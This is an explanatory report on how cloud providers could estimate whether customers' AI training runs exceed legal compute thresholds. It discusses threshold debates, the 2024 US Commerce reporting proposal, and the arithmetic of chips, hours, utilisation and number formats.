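# How cloud providers could detect customer training runs that cross compute thresholds

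## What is a compute threshold, and why look to cloud providers?

A compute threshold is a number of computing operations fixed in law. A company that uses more operations than that to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties, typically to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities and protect it against theft. The EU AI Act sets the number at 10^25, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The company that trains the model (the model developer) counts the operations and reports the total itself. But many developers train on machines that belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing hardware on which customers run their own software. Because the provider owns the machines and bills for their use, it seems well placed to check the developer's figure. How well it could do so depends on what it can learn about a customer's work without looking inside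 it.

### Operations, rates and clusters

Today's AI models consist largely of numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such calculation, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

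That total is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. FLOP/s is like the flow from a tap, and FLOP is like the water in the bath. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s. An A100 running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. It would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25. A thousand A100s would need about a year, and ten thousand a little over five weeks. Real training takes longer because no workload keeps a chip at its peak rate the whole time. The share of the peak rate that a workload achieves is called its utilisation.

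The A100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the simple, parallel arithmetic that AI requires. A single computer, or node, holds one or more accelerators, and a fast network links many nodes into a cluster that can work on one task. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on what cloud providers could do for regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate that the largest training runs of 2024 probably used tens of thousands of accelerators at once.

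Accelerators do other work besides training. Once a developer has a finished model, the same chips run it for users, which is called inference, and every chatbot answer requires more operations. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, comes between training and inference. Some customers have no AI model and rent accelerators for graphics or scientific simulation.

### Why lawmakers count operations

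Regulators who want to single out the riskiest models cannot test a model before it exists, but its developer can estimate the training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. Developers have to do this anyway to plan a budget. Training compute is also related to capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable.

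Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the hardware for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume an hourly price they call optimistic and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore leaves out most start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler also argue that a cloud provider could in principle verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, whereas checking a claim about the model's abilities may require access to the model itself. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly called for a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold, even if it is imperfect, in its comments on a draft report on frontier AI for California. California's law has since adopted 10^26 operations, the figure in a 2023 US executive order, according to National Law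 Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They say that compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is loose. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. That closer look, not the filter, should then determine what safety measures a developer has to take. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter for online platforms, where reaching 45 million monthly users in the Union triggers a duty to assess risks.

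Critics think even that is too generous. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no policy has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. This comparison is weaker evidence about compute than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use as many operations as a large one trained on little. Hooker and her opponents mostly agree that better data and training methods also let developers get more from each operation, but they disagree about what follows. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold. Hooker thinks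 the link is changing too fast for any fixed number, and would prefer a threshold that resets automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, alongside an index of several measures.

Another objection is that a developer can get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing time for each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose a model was trained with 10^24 operations, well under every threshold above, and its inference compute is then multiplied by 10,000. Four tenfold steps at 0.7 each come to 2.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27. Ord adds that many techniques stop improving results before they can use that much extra compute, though he saw developers raising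 that limit quickly. If he is right, a provider could correctly establish that no customer had crossed the threshold and still be hosting a model as capable as those above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts this objection but keeps the threshold, only as a useful pre-screen at the training stage.

Compute thresholds also face practical objections. According to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a threshold adds to the commercial reasons developers already have to find ways of using less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute but keeps the same methods gets a weaker model, which is hardly an evasion. Another objection is the number of models that will cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The European Commission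 has the power and the duty to amend the EU threshold when technology requires it, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so, with tens of models about to cross it.

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some want them, some want none, and others would accept them only in combination with closer measures of risk. Most of the dispute is about whether a threshold picks out the right models, which doesn't affect how well a provider can count operations. Hooker's criticism that existing policies under-specify how to count FLOP does affect providers directly, because they cannot check a total unless someone has defined what goes into it.

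### What the provider sees

A cloud customer requests a number of accelerators of a given type, connected by a given network, and either rents them on demand or reserves them for days or months. The provider supplies the building, power, cooling and connections and maintains the hardware, while the customer brings the code and data.

This arrangement gives the provider a good deal of information, which Heim and colleagues surveyed by talking to providers and reading their privacy policies. To bill a customer, the provider must know who the customer is, which hardware it rents and for how many hours. The hardware and hours are difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify, while a name or address is much easier. Providers also collect telemetry for maintenance, meaning routine readings from the hardware such as power draw and the traffic between nodes. Some also record how busy each accelerator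 is.

Providers normally cannot see a customer's code, training data or training settings. Cloud services are designed this way because customers would not otherwise trust providers with valuable secrets. Under their terms of service, providers do not access customer data unless they have permission, need access to keep the cluster working, or are legally ordered to.

A compute threshold applies to a single model, but a cloud provider sees only the customer's account, the hardware rented and the hours used. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 A100s for eight weeks. At their peak rate, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold. The bill could be the same whether the customer put all of that compute into one model, trained five models with 3 × 10^24 operations each (all well below the threshold), ran a public chatbot, or left half of the machines idle.

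To get from the invoice to the threshold, the provider has to answer three questions.

1. **How much computing did the customer do, or could it have done?** Heim and colleagues call the estimating of this quantity compute accounting, and they call what a customer could have done with its hardware and time its compute budget. The budget is a ceiling. If it lies below the threshold, the customer cannot have crossed the threshold on that provider's machines alone, and this disposes of nearly everyone, since few customers rent on such a scale. A budget above the threshold shows only that a crossing was possible.

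2. **Was the computing training?** Deciding from outside what kind of work the hardware is doing is workload classification. Size is a clue, because a customer who asks for tens of thousands of tightly connected accelerators is more likely than others to be planning a large training run. But large-scale inference needs a lot of accelerators too, so classification has to draw on how the hardware behaves as well as on how much of it there is.

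3. **Did it go into one model?** A provider that has correctly identified eight weeks of training still does not know whether it was looking at one run or at five in succession. Mistakes are possible in the other direction as well. If the developer began the model on another company's cluster, a total that seems safely low is only part of the real one.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. For example, precise meters on every chip would show how many operations took place but not what they were for.

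### Providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud providers to help regulate AI, because self-reporting by developers is weak. Developers do most advanced AI work in private, have growing reasons to obscure it, and faced no robust system of spot checks under either the US order or the EU Act. The proposal drew on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which argues that hardware is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can deny people access, anyone with access can count the chips, and only a few companies make those chips. A cloud provider also usually serves several developers, so a regulator can reach many of them through one firm.

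Under the proposal, providers would have four roles. As *securers*, they would protect models and data from theft, extending what they already do for customers. According to the paper, ordinary defences are adequate against opportunists but almost certainly inadequate against a state's hackers. As *record keepers*, they would retain information about who used how much computing, to hand over when the law requires it or to help trace a model after an accident. This role is the easiest because most of the records already exist. As *verifiers*, they would actively check customers' claims. A developer might declare that it used a large cluster to train several small models rather than one large one, and the provider would check whether the hardware's behaviour fitted that account and flag any mismatch. As *enforcers*, they could withhold machines from a customer until it proved that it had notified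 the government of a planned run, or cut off a customer that broke the rules.

Banks are the model for much of this. They check who their customers are, keep records, ask about suspicious transactions and report some of them, and they look harder at customers who pose more risk. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers able to host the largest training runs are far fewer than banks, which should make such a scheme easier to operate. They also warn that a developer could split up a training run, just as people split one payment into several small ones to avoid a bank's automatic reports.

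A cloud provider has a harder task than a bank, however, because a bank knows the exact size of a transfer, which is what its reporting rule refers to. The provider has to estimate the number of operations and then work out which model, if any, they belong to. Heim and colleagues thought providers could largely answer the first two questions with data they already had, at least for very large workloads, but said that checking finer details, such as which data went into a model, was impossible without seeing the customer's code or data. They offered the scheme as a conceptual model, not a plan ready for use.

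Two years later, the gap they wanted providers to fill was still open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the US, and finds that all three relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. The US order had depended on cloud providers being able to identify and report the relevant training, which the paper counts among the assumptions that remain unverified.

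## What did the US propose in 2024 that cloud providers report?

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers tell the government when foreign customers train large AI models on their machines. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs US export controls. It would have given providers some of the record-keeping and verifying work that Heim and colleagues described the same year. The text uses the American term infrastructure as a service (IaaS) for what a cloud provider sells.

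### Two executive orders

The proposal drew on two presidential orders issued almost three years apart. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them to spy or steal data, and then moved quickly to other rented servers. Some went through foreign resellers, companies that rent capacity from a US provider and rent it out again, which might keep no record of their customers' identities. The order required Commerce to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers. In September 2021, Commerce asked the public how to do this and received 21 comments.

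President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person deals with a US provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden placed the order under a 2015 national emergency over foreign hacking.

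The duty is narrow because the emergency concerns foreign threats. A US company could train a model of any size for itself without its cloud provider reporting anything. Order 14110 required separate reports from developers and from the owners of large computing clusters.

### Who would report, and about whom

Any US person that offers an IaaS product, including a US reseller, would have to report. The definition covers a provider's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries, so whether a data centre abroad is covered could depend on the company's legal structure. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers report to them, and pass those reports to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller failed to comply and did not fix the problem, the provider would have to suspend the reseller's service.

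A customer is foreign if it is not a US person. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. The customer identification programme matters for detection because providers must know who their customers are to apply this test. Providers would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, email addresses and the IP addresses they connect from. If the customer is a company, providers would also identify the individuals who control it or own at least 25 per cent of it.

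If the customer and all those individuals turn out to be US persons, the rest of the rule does not apply, including the duty to report training. A foreign developer that successfully posed as American would therefore avoid the rule before anyone measured its compute. Some commenters had warned in 2021 that malicious customers were savvy enough to get round identity checks. The rule's first check therefore depends on names and addresses, which are some of the provider's least reliable information. The programme's record-keeping requirements also cover only identity, not the hardware and hours that determine how much compute a customer used.

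### Which models would count

A provider would have to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a particular kind of model. Commerce defines a transaction as any transfer of value, proposed or completed, so the duty to report can arise before training starts. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning but not inference.

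Under the proposal, a "large AI model with potential capabilities" of use in malicious cyber activity, or covered model for short, must be able to help with some aspect of a cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities or tricking people into giving up passwords. It must also either have "technical parameters of concern" or meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model, a term from Order 14110. A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, works across many contexts, and performs well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security.

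A cloud provider can see almost none of this, because the parameters and data are inside the customer's software and the capabilities may not exist until training is over. But a model also counts automatically if it meets technical conditions that the Secretary of Commerce publishes. The Bureau wrote that these might include "the compute used to pre-train the model exceeding a specified quantity". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, before fine-tuning. If the Secretary published such a condition, a provider could compare the specified quantity with its own records.

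The proposed regulation contains no compute threshold, though Order 14110 set one of 10^26 operations. According to the Bureau's preamble (the explanation that precedes the legal text), reports would cover runs that meet the order's criteria or others set by the Secretary. The 10^26 threshold would therefore presumably have applied until the Secretary chose something else. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that, without narrow technical parameters, the definition could include any sufficiently large model.

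### What counts as knowledge

A provider would have to report only when it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Commerce took its definition of the word from its export regulations. It includes knowing that something exists or is substantially certain to happen, and being aware of a high probability that it exists or will happen. Regulators may infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids learning them. The law firm Gibson Dunn calls such avoidance wilful blindness in *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024).

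The Bureau departed from this standard in the preamble, where it describes a violation as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about. "Should know" normally covers more than awareness of a high probability, because it can include a provider that was careless and suspected nothing. A report is also due within 15 days after the transaction occurs "or" the provider has knowledge of it, so on a literal reading the deadline could pass before the provider knew there was anything to report.

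### Three customers

Suppose that the Secretary had adopted 10^26 operations as the technical condition, and that three foreign companies rent accelerators from one US provider.

The first company announces that it will train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. This is close to an example in the proposed rule, in which a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a model whose specifications meet the conditions. The provider has 15 days to report the run. It knows about the run without having to detect it, because the customer has said how much computing it will do, that the work is training, and that it will all go into one model. In another of the rule's examples, a US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and the transaction becomes reportable when changes made during training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

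The second company rents 40,000 A100s for a year without saying why. At their peak rate, those chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^26 operations in that time. The company would cross the threshold if it ran them at roughly a quarter of that rate and used them all to train one model. The provider can calculate this from the invoice, but the invoice would look the same if the company were running a chatbot or training ten smaller models.

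The third company rents 500 A100s for three months. Even at peak performance, they could perform only about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, less than one eightieth of the threshold. The provider can therefore tell that the rental is too small to cross the threshold, even without knowing what the customer is doing.

Even so, the provider would have to keep track of the small customer. If the customer extended its rental until the compute budget passed 10^26 operations, the transaction could become reportable, because the rule covers a "development or update in the arrangements". The rule is less clear about a customer that signs a series of separate small rentals. The duty applies to transactions, and the text doesn't require providers to add them up. The definition of a transaction does include arrangements designed for evasion, but only evasion of a different section, which would let Commerce restrict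 hackers' access to cloud services.

A provider could clear the small customer based on its compute budget only if the Secretary also chose a compute condition. Under the broader definition, the provider would have to ask whether the customer was training a dangerous model with tens of billions of parameters. A model of that size trained on little data can take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a compute budget of 10^24 operations would not rule it out.

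### Is capacity enough?

It is hard to say whether a provider must report a company that rents 40,000 chips without saying what they are for, because that depends on what "could result" means.

Order 14110 addressed foreign persons who transact "to train" a model. Commerce changed the test from purpose to possibility by covering transactions that "could result" in training. In one passage of the preamble, the Bureau went further and referred to a transaction that "could allow that foreign person to train" a covered model, which comes close to describing capacity.

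Taken literally, these words mean the knowledge standard hardly limits what providers must report. A provider has to be nearly certain only that the customer could train one enormous model. It might be certain of that even if it saw only a one-in-ten chance that its silent customer was actually doing so. Providers would then have to report every foreign rental with a large enough compute budget, including those for chatbots and weather simulations. They would need to estimate how much computing the customer could do, but could ignore whether it was training and how many models were involved.

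The Bureau's examples suggest that it meant something narrower. All four include a fact about training as well as hardware. In one, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own computing services. The transaction is covered because the investor has "reason to believe" that the foreign company intends to use the credits to train a covered model. If capacity were enough, coverage would depend on the size of the credits, and the foreign company's intentions would be irrelevant. The Bureau may also have used the word "could" because the report is due within days of the deal, when a training run of several months has produced nothing yet and may still fail.

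The required contents of the report also suggest that providers would rely on what customers tell them. A provider would have to give the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and completion dates, and information about training practices and accelerators. It would also have to describe how the model's weights (its trained parameters) are kept secure, and list any incidents in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to weights or source code. It would certify all of this as "true, correct, and complete". A provider that knows only the size of a rental could hardly give a training run's start date, because it may not know whether the customer is training a model at all. Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which is plausible if the customer has already explained its plans but very optimistic if the provider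 has to investigate.

Capacity alone probably would not have triggered a report, but the wording is loose enough that a cautious provider might have reported every large foreign rental. Commerce could have settled this in the final rule. It asked commenters which "Red Flags", or warning signs, should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a model that met the order's conditions. A rental above a certain size would have been an obvious candidate. A provider would then have presumed that a foreign customer renting that much capacity was training such a model, unless it had some reason to think otherwise.

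### Would a provider have to look?

The reporting section would require providers to disclose how they detect training, but it does not order them to monitor their customers. Each provider would describe its identification programme to Commerce when the programme began and update the description every year. The form would include the provider's procedures for identifying foreign customers who transact to train covered models, and the software or other tools it used to detect such training. Commerce set detailed minimum requirements for checking identity but none for detecting training, so a provider whose only tool was a question on the sign-up form could apparently comply by reporting that.

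Commerce would have had some ways to press such a provider to do more. It could assess how likely foreign developers were to use the provider's service for covered training, recommend new measures, and request an audit. But a provider could avoid much of this if Commerce approved its programme for deterring abuse of its services and exempted it from the identification rules. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs, but would not have to file the form describing how it detects them. The abuse programme would not fill this gap, because it is meant to catch malicious cyber activity rather than ordinary training runs.

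That leaves the knowledge standard as the incentive, and it works reasonably well against a provider that suspects something but chooses not to investigate. Suppose an engineer notices that the silent customer's 40,000 chips have behaved for two months as if they were training one model, and a manager tells her to stop checking. That is wilful avoidance, and regulators could treat the provider as if it knew about the training run. The provider also can't claim it didn't know how much hardware it rented out, because it bills the customer for that hardware.

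The proposed reporting requirement works much less well against a provider that never set up monitoring. Providers choose how much telemetry to keep and whether anyone examines it for signs of training, and a regulator could later accuse them of ignoring anything they measured. The proposed civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Heim and Koessler put the hardware for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so the penalty for a single missed report could be about $140 million. Wilful violations carried criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau wrote that knowing violations could lead to criminal penalties, while unintentional ones were more likely to lead to civil penalties. A provider that looked, found a covered run and failed to report it would therefore risk harsher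 penalties than one that had never looked.

So the rule would have discouraged providers from ignoring what they already knew, while giving them a reason not to learn more. Commerce might have corrected this by putting the words "should know" in the regulation as well as the preamble. Investigating customers also carries legal risks, because the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, restricts what providers can disclose about them. Commerce has since tried another remedy in its export rule of November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule keeps the same definition of knowledge. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule presumes a hardware supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre withholds information about its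 customers.

### How the industry responded

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it presented the 2021 comments as having made it consistent with the industry's own understanding of its products. Those comments mostly concerned identity checks and could not have helped much with AI training, because Order 14110 was not issued until two years later. Most commenters expected substantial costs, and some warned that restrictions on particular foreign users would drive business to providers in other countries.

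i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the proposal and that it had several "fatal flaws". The association expected the proposal to harm a wide range of companies, people around the world who value the privacy of their data, and ultimately US national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign actors should not be able to exploit American cloud services for cyberattacks, but argued that deficiencies in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

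These objections are to the scheme as a whole, and they support the criticisms above only indirectly. Morrison Foerster's warning about the definition is more relevant to detection. If the covered models include any sufficiently large model, and "could result" includes any sufficiently large rental, a provider can use only size to identify them.

### What became of the proposal

Commerce took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024. That December, the proposal and the separate rule on reports from AI developers and cluster owners were still on the Bureau's regulatory agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

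It is uncertain whether the proposed rule is still pending. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Trump extended the hacking emergency for another year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), which cites Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and notes that Order 14110 was revoked, but does not mention the proposed rule. Neither document records a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

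The revocation of Order 14110 weakened the legal basis for the training reports more than the basis for the identity checks. Commerce could still use Order 13984 to require US providers to verify their foreign customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had based the training reports on Order 14110, and would now need another legal basis for them. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities might offer one, since it names Order 13984 and the emergency powers statutes but not Order 14110. That basis would be weak, however, because the Bureau's own summary of Order 13984 covers customers' identities, the records providers keep of them, and ways to shut out hackers, but not training AI models.

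## What can rented capacity and time reveal about a training run?

A cloud provider that had to report large training runs would start with its invoices, from which it can calculate the maximum compute each customer could have used. The amount actually used depends on chip utilization, which invoices don't show. For a customer near a threshold, utilization can determine whether the customer crossed it.

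### From chips and hours to operations

The calculation is a single multiplication:

**operations = accelerators × peak rate × utilisation × seconds**

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend that regulators rely mainly on this method. It is simple, works with any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design. A provider can get the number of accelerators and the time in seconds from its own records and the peak rate from the manufacturer's specifications, but it has to assume or measure the utilisation.

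The peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Training usually uses 16 bits, for which Lockwood lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Training runs for the most advanced models usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so 90 days is a reasonable period to test. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one H100 at full peak would perform about 7.7 × 10^21 operations. Dividing each total by that figure gives the number of chips needed.

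| Operations | H100s needed over 90 days at 34% utilisation | H100s needed over 90 days at full peak | Chip-hours at full peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 38 | 13 | 28,000 |
| 10^25 | 3,800 | 1,300 | 2.8 million |
| 10^26 | 38,000 | 13,000 | 28 million |

The 34 per cent column estimates what a competent developer would need, using an assumption from Heim and colleagues. The full-peak column can be used to rule customers out, because a customer with fewer chips could not have reached the total in that time using 16-bit numbers. The last column is in chip-hours, so it applies to rentals of any length. A customer with 3,200 H100s would need a year to accumulate 28 million chip-hours, and one with 100,000 would need less than 12 days.

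The table also shows that the test rules out fewer customers when the threshold is lower. Thirteen H100s fill less than two eight-chip servers, so a test at 10^23 would leave many ordinary customers under suspicion. Far fewer customers can rent the 1,300 needed for 10^25, the EU's threshold. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, reported that a customer wanting more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider because the chips were scarce. With 512 H100s, a customer would need about 228 days at peak 16-bit throughput to reach 10^25. So at the time, a provider would probably have spoken to any customer who could cross the EU's threshold within a few months.

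Chip-hours are a better measure of a training run's compute than dollars, because prices vary with the contract and the market while a given chip's peak rate stays the same. Heim and Egan estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour, five times the figure that Heim and Koessler give for the same number of operations.

### Why published chip counts differ

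Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The table above gives 38,000 for the same total, period and utilisation, so the two estimates must use different peak rates. The table uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, while 60,000 chips implies about 630 trillion. Heim and colleagues do not state a peak rate with their estimate. Nvidia sells slower versions of the H100, but they do not account for the whole difference. The specifications in Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* imply a 16-bit peak of about 757 trillion FLOP/s for the version that plugs into a standard expansion slot, and at that rate the customer would need 50,000 chips.

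Heim and Egan, one of whom also worked on the larger figure, estimate that 48,000 H100s would reach the same total in 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. This implies a peak of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Adjusted to 90 days and 34 per cent utilisation, their estimate comes to 38,000 chips, the same as in the table.

A provider that set its warning level at 60,000 chips could miss training runs that cross the compute threshold. A customer using 45,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations without reaching that warning level.

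A provider can just as easily overestimate the computation. NVIDIA advertises a 16-bit rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, with an asterisk that, according to Tübingen ML Cloud, means "with sparsity". The rate without sparsity is half as high. With sparsity, developers set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip the calculations involving them. The advertised rate includes those skipped calculations. Ordinary training does not use this pattern, so a provider that put 1,979 trillion into the formula would double its estimate of the computation the customer performed.

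### Utilisation

Even with the right peak rate, a provider that has only the invoice has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish.

Over 90 days, a developer would need about 22,000 H100s to reach 10^26 at 60 per cent utilisation, and 65,000 at 20 per cent. The assumed 34 per cent is proportionally near the middle of that range, so the true total could be higher or lower than the provider's estimate by a factor of about 1.7. Developers are held to a stricter standard. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based approach in its guidelines on estimating training compute, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that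 estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer can meet that standard because it knows how fast its own run is going.

The developer can also check the result with a method that the provider cannot use. The developer multiplies the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. The six is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations this way, and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. They report that this method and the hardware formula usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses.

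Llama also shows that a provider cannot work out a run's total computation from the size of the cluster alone. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s. To perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, those chips would need 136 days at 20 per cent utilisation, 68 days at 40 per cent or 45 days at 60 per cent. If Meta had rented the chips for 68 days and used them at 40 per cent, a provider that assumed 20 per cent would have estimated 1.9 × 10^25 operations. That is half the real total but still above the 10^25 threshold. Errors in estimating utilisation matter most for customers whose capacity is within a few multiples of the threshold.

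### Number formats and newer chips

Halving the number of bits used to represent each number typically doubles a chip's calculation speed. Lockwood gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. This matches the advertised 16-bit rate with sparsity, but at 8 bits the chip actually performs all the operations counted. Erben and colleagues recommend counting an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, since models trained with the same number of operations at either precision differ only marginally in ability. They describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least in public, and 8-bit training as promising.

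The full-peak column of the table is therefore less safe than it looks. Suppose a customer rents 12,000 H100s for 90 days. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform 9.2 × 10^25 operations, so a provider using the table would conclude that the customer could not cross 10^26. At their 8-bit peak, they could perform twice as many, and the customer would cross the threshold at 54 per cent of that rate, which is high but within the usual range. The provider cannot tell the number format from the invoice, so it can safely rule a customer out only by using the peak for the fastest format in which the customer might train. For H100s running in 8-bit, the limit for 10^26 falls from 13,000 chips to 6,500.

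Faster chips lower the limit again. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak 16-bit speed of roughly 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. The table below repeats the 10^26 row for different chips and formats.

| Chip and number format | Peak rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips for 10^26 in 90 days at 34% | Chips at full peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 121,000 | 41,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 38,000 | 13,000 |
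| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 19,000 | 6,500 |
| B200, 16-bit | about 2,250 | 17,000 | 5,700 |
| B200, 8-bit | about 4,500 | 8,400 | 2,900 |

A warning level written as a number of chips would therefore go out of date quickly. In three months, 5,000 A100s cannot come near 10^26 operations, but 5,000 B200s could conceivably reach it in 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips are not always faster, though. According to Lockwood, Nvidia's H200 has the same computing performance as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The provider has to look up the performance of each chip model it rents out, and export rules that rate chips by capacity already have a measure for this.

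### Idle time and restarts

Customers pay for reserved machines whether or not they use them, so the invoice can be the same for a training run above a compute threshold as for one below it. Suppose a developer reserves 5,000 H100s for 90 days. If it trains throughout at 34 per cent utilisation, it performs 1.3 × 10^25 operations and crosses the EU's threshold. If it spends the first four weeks preparing its data and trains at the same rate for the remaining 62 days, it performs 9 × 10^24 operations and stays just below the threshold.

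Hardware failures should add little error to a provider's estimate of a training run's compute. Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. After each one, the developer normally returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost work. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent. A provider can safely ignore an error of that size when utilisation itself is uncertain by a factor of three.

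Restarts are a bigger problem when the developer abandons a run after several weeks and begins again. The chips performed the abandoned operations and the provider billed for them, but the finished model may use none of that work. The law that sets the threshold has to settle whether those operations count toward the model's total. Until the provider knows the legal answer and the run's history, it can only treat the whole amount as an upper limit on that total.

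### Measuring the hardware

Every estimate so far has used billing records and an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate a theoretical compute budget. An empirical compute budget replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements taken while the hardware is running.

The word "theoretical" covers both an upper limit on the operations a customer could have performed and an estimate of how many it probably did. Heim and colleagues include an assumed average utilisation when they explain how to work out this budget, but they also describe the result as an upper limit, which is true only if the assumed utilisation is 100 per cent. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 90 days. If the provider assumes 34 per cent utilisation, it calculates 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26. If the customer actually achieved 50 per cent, it performed 1.2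 × 10^26. A provider should therefore assume 100 per cent utilisation when it wants to rule out that a customer crossed the threshold, and use 34 per cent only to estimate what the customer probably did.

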